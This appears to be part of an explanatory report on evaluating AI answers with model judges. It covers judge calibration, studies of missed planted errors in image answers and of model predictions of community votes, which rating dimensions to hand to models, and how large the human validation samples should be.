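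Maia Polo and colleagues brought model judges' scores closer to human ratings without retraining the judges. They used between 20 and 320 human labels to convert each judge's output into the probability that a person would give each score. A developer who does this should test the converted scores on other items, since they will naturally fit the labels used for the conversion.

### Errors that judges miss in images

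Agreement with people is a poor test of correctness when people miss errors too. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, therefore planted errors in good answers to questions about images, such as changing a dalmatian to a labrador or a 15% rise in population to 12%. Human reviewers confirmed that each of the 1,253 errors should lower the score. The table shows the share that each judge missed:

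| What the judge did | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer one overall score | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Scored an answer on each dimension | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Chose between the original and the altered answer | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Chose between them on each dimension | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| Scored the altered answer using the original as a reference | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |

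When the judges scored each answer on its own, they had the most trouble detecting errors about visible objects, their properties and their positions, and errors about cultural or contextual meaning. They detected both kinds much more easily when they saw the two answers together. Scoring separate dimensions such as trustworthiness and visual grounding (whether the image supports the claims) also helped, but a general rubric without them mostly made single scores slightly worse. Sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its written explanation but didn't lower the score.

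What counts as a miss depends on the format. With a single score, the judge misses if the score doesn't change. In a comparison, it misses if it fails to choose the original, and with a reference, if it gives the altered answer full marks.

Khan and colleagues also included edits that should not affect the score, such as paraphrases. Overall scores changed for 56% to 68% of the planted errors but also for 50% to 57% of the harmless edits, so some of the apparent detections were probably random variation. Side-by-side comparison makes judges sensitive to errors, but when they compared answers without separate dimensions, they also failed to treat the two as equal in 82% to 87% of the harmless cases.

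Judges did worse on computer-generated images, where they missed 46% to 55% of the errors when giving a single overall score. The hardest errors to catch were physical impossibilities, such as shadows that point toward the light. More reasoning time didn't reliably help, and in comparisons it usually made the judges worse.

Stronger models have since come out, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The experiment also did not include people judging the same items unaided. Hurried, untrained annotators might not catch more errors than a model judge, since non-experts often failed to favor the more accurate answer in the earlier test of planted errors in text.

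### Model preference and real votes

Even a judge that matches annotators may not predict what people respond to outside a test. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and asked four models to predict the order. The average rank correlations were −0.13 for ChatGPT, −0.08 for DeepSeek, about zero for Llama and 0.18 for Claude. A simple predictor based on the meaning of the text reached 0.21.

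The researchers also asked models to write answers aimed at four levels of engagement. For higher levels, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real votes were more associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit logic. A predictor trained on the models' answers ranked other model-written answers almost perfectly (0.947) but failed on real answers (−0.073).

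Votes are an imperfect measure of quality. Ranking answers within a question controls for the question's popularity, but an answer can still get more votes because it was posted early or its author is famous. When annotators compared ordinary AI answers with matched real ones, they preferred the AI answers 60% of the time. Votes and side-by-side choices can therefore rank answers differently, and a judge that fails to predict votes may still predict annotators' choices.

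### Which dimensions to hand to a model

Correctness is the dimension best suited to a model judge when a reliable reference answer exists, because the judge only has to compare two texts. The judge's prompt should include the reference and ask for a separate correctness score. An expert should check a random sample of the verdicts as well as the disputed ones. The judge can flag possible errors about fine details in images, but a person needs to look at the image before a developer relies on the score.

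Developers can also reasonably leave fluency and formatting faults to a model judge, since they can test it on answers with deliberate grammar mistakes or broken tables. They can delegate relevance if the judge's input makes clear what the user wanted.

Human raters should continue to score richness, creativity, tone and overall preference, because tastes differ most on these dimensions and a reference answer can't settle the differences. A model can filter out clear failures first, leaving raters more time for close comparisons.

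### How large the human sample should be

About 100 items, each labeled by at least three people, are often enough to decide whether a model judge can replace an annotator on one task. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge better than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Yes-or-no labels require more items. The same 100 responses can serve for several rating dimensions, but a benchmark that mixes photo questions with creative writing needs a separate sample for each.

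Measuring how often a judge catches rare errors requires a different sample. If 10% of responses contain a factual error, 100 responses include only about ten. A judge that catches eight of them has an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 94%. Planting 300 errors would reduce the margin of error to about 5 points.

Comparing two similar models takes more human work, because the judge may be biased toward one of them. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points across responses. People would have to score about 260 responses from each model to measure the bias to within 0.12 points, the gap between the two Gemini models on MultiVox. A developer would also need to repeat the check when the judge changes or when new models write in a noticeably different style.
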